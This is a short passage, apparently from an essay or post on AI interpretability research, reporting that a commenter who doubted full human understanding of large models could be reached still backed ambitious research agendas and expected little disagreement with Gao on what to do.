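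Most people in this debate would still support some of both. The commenter who told Gao that full human understanding of a large model was unattainable also liked most of the ambitious research agendas and wanted them in the field's portfolio. This was partly because they seemed more likely to remain useful for very different AI systems. The commenter thought it "quite plausible that we don't disagree much on what actions to take".
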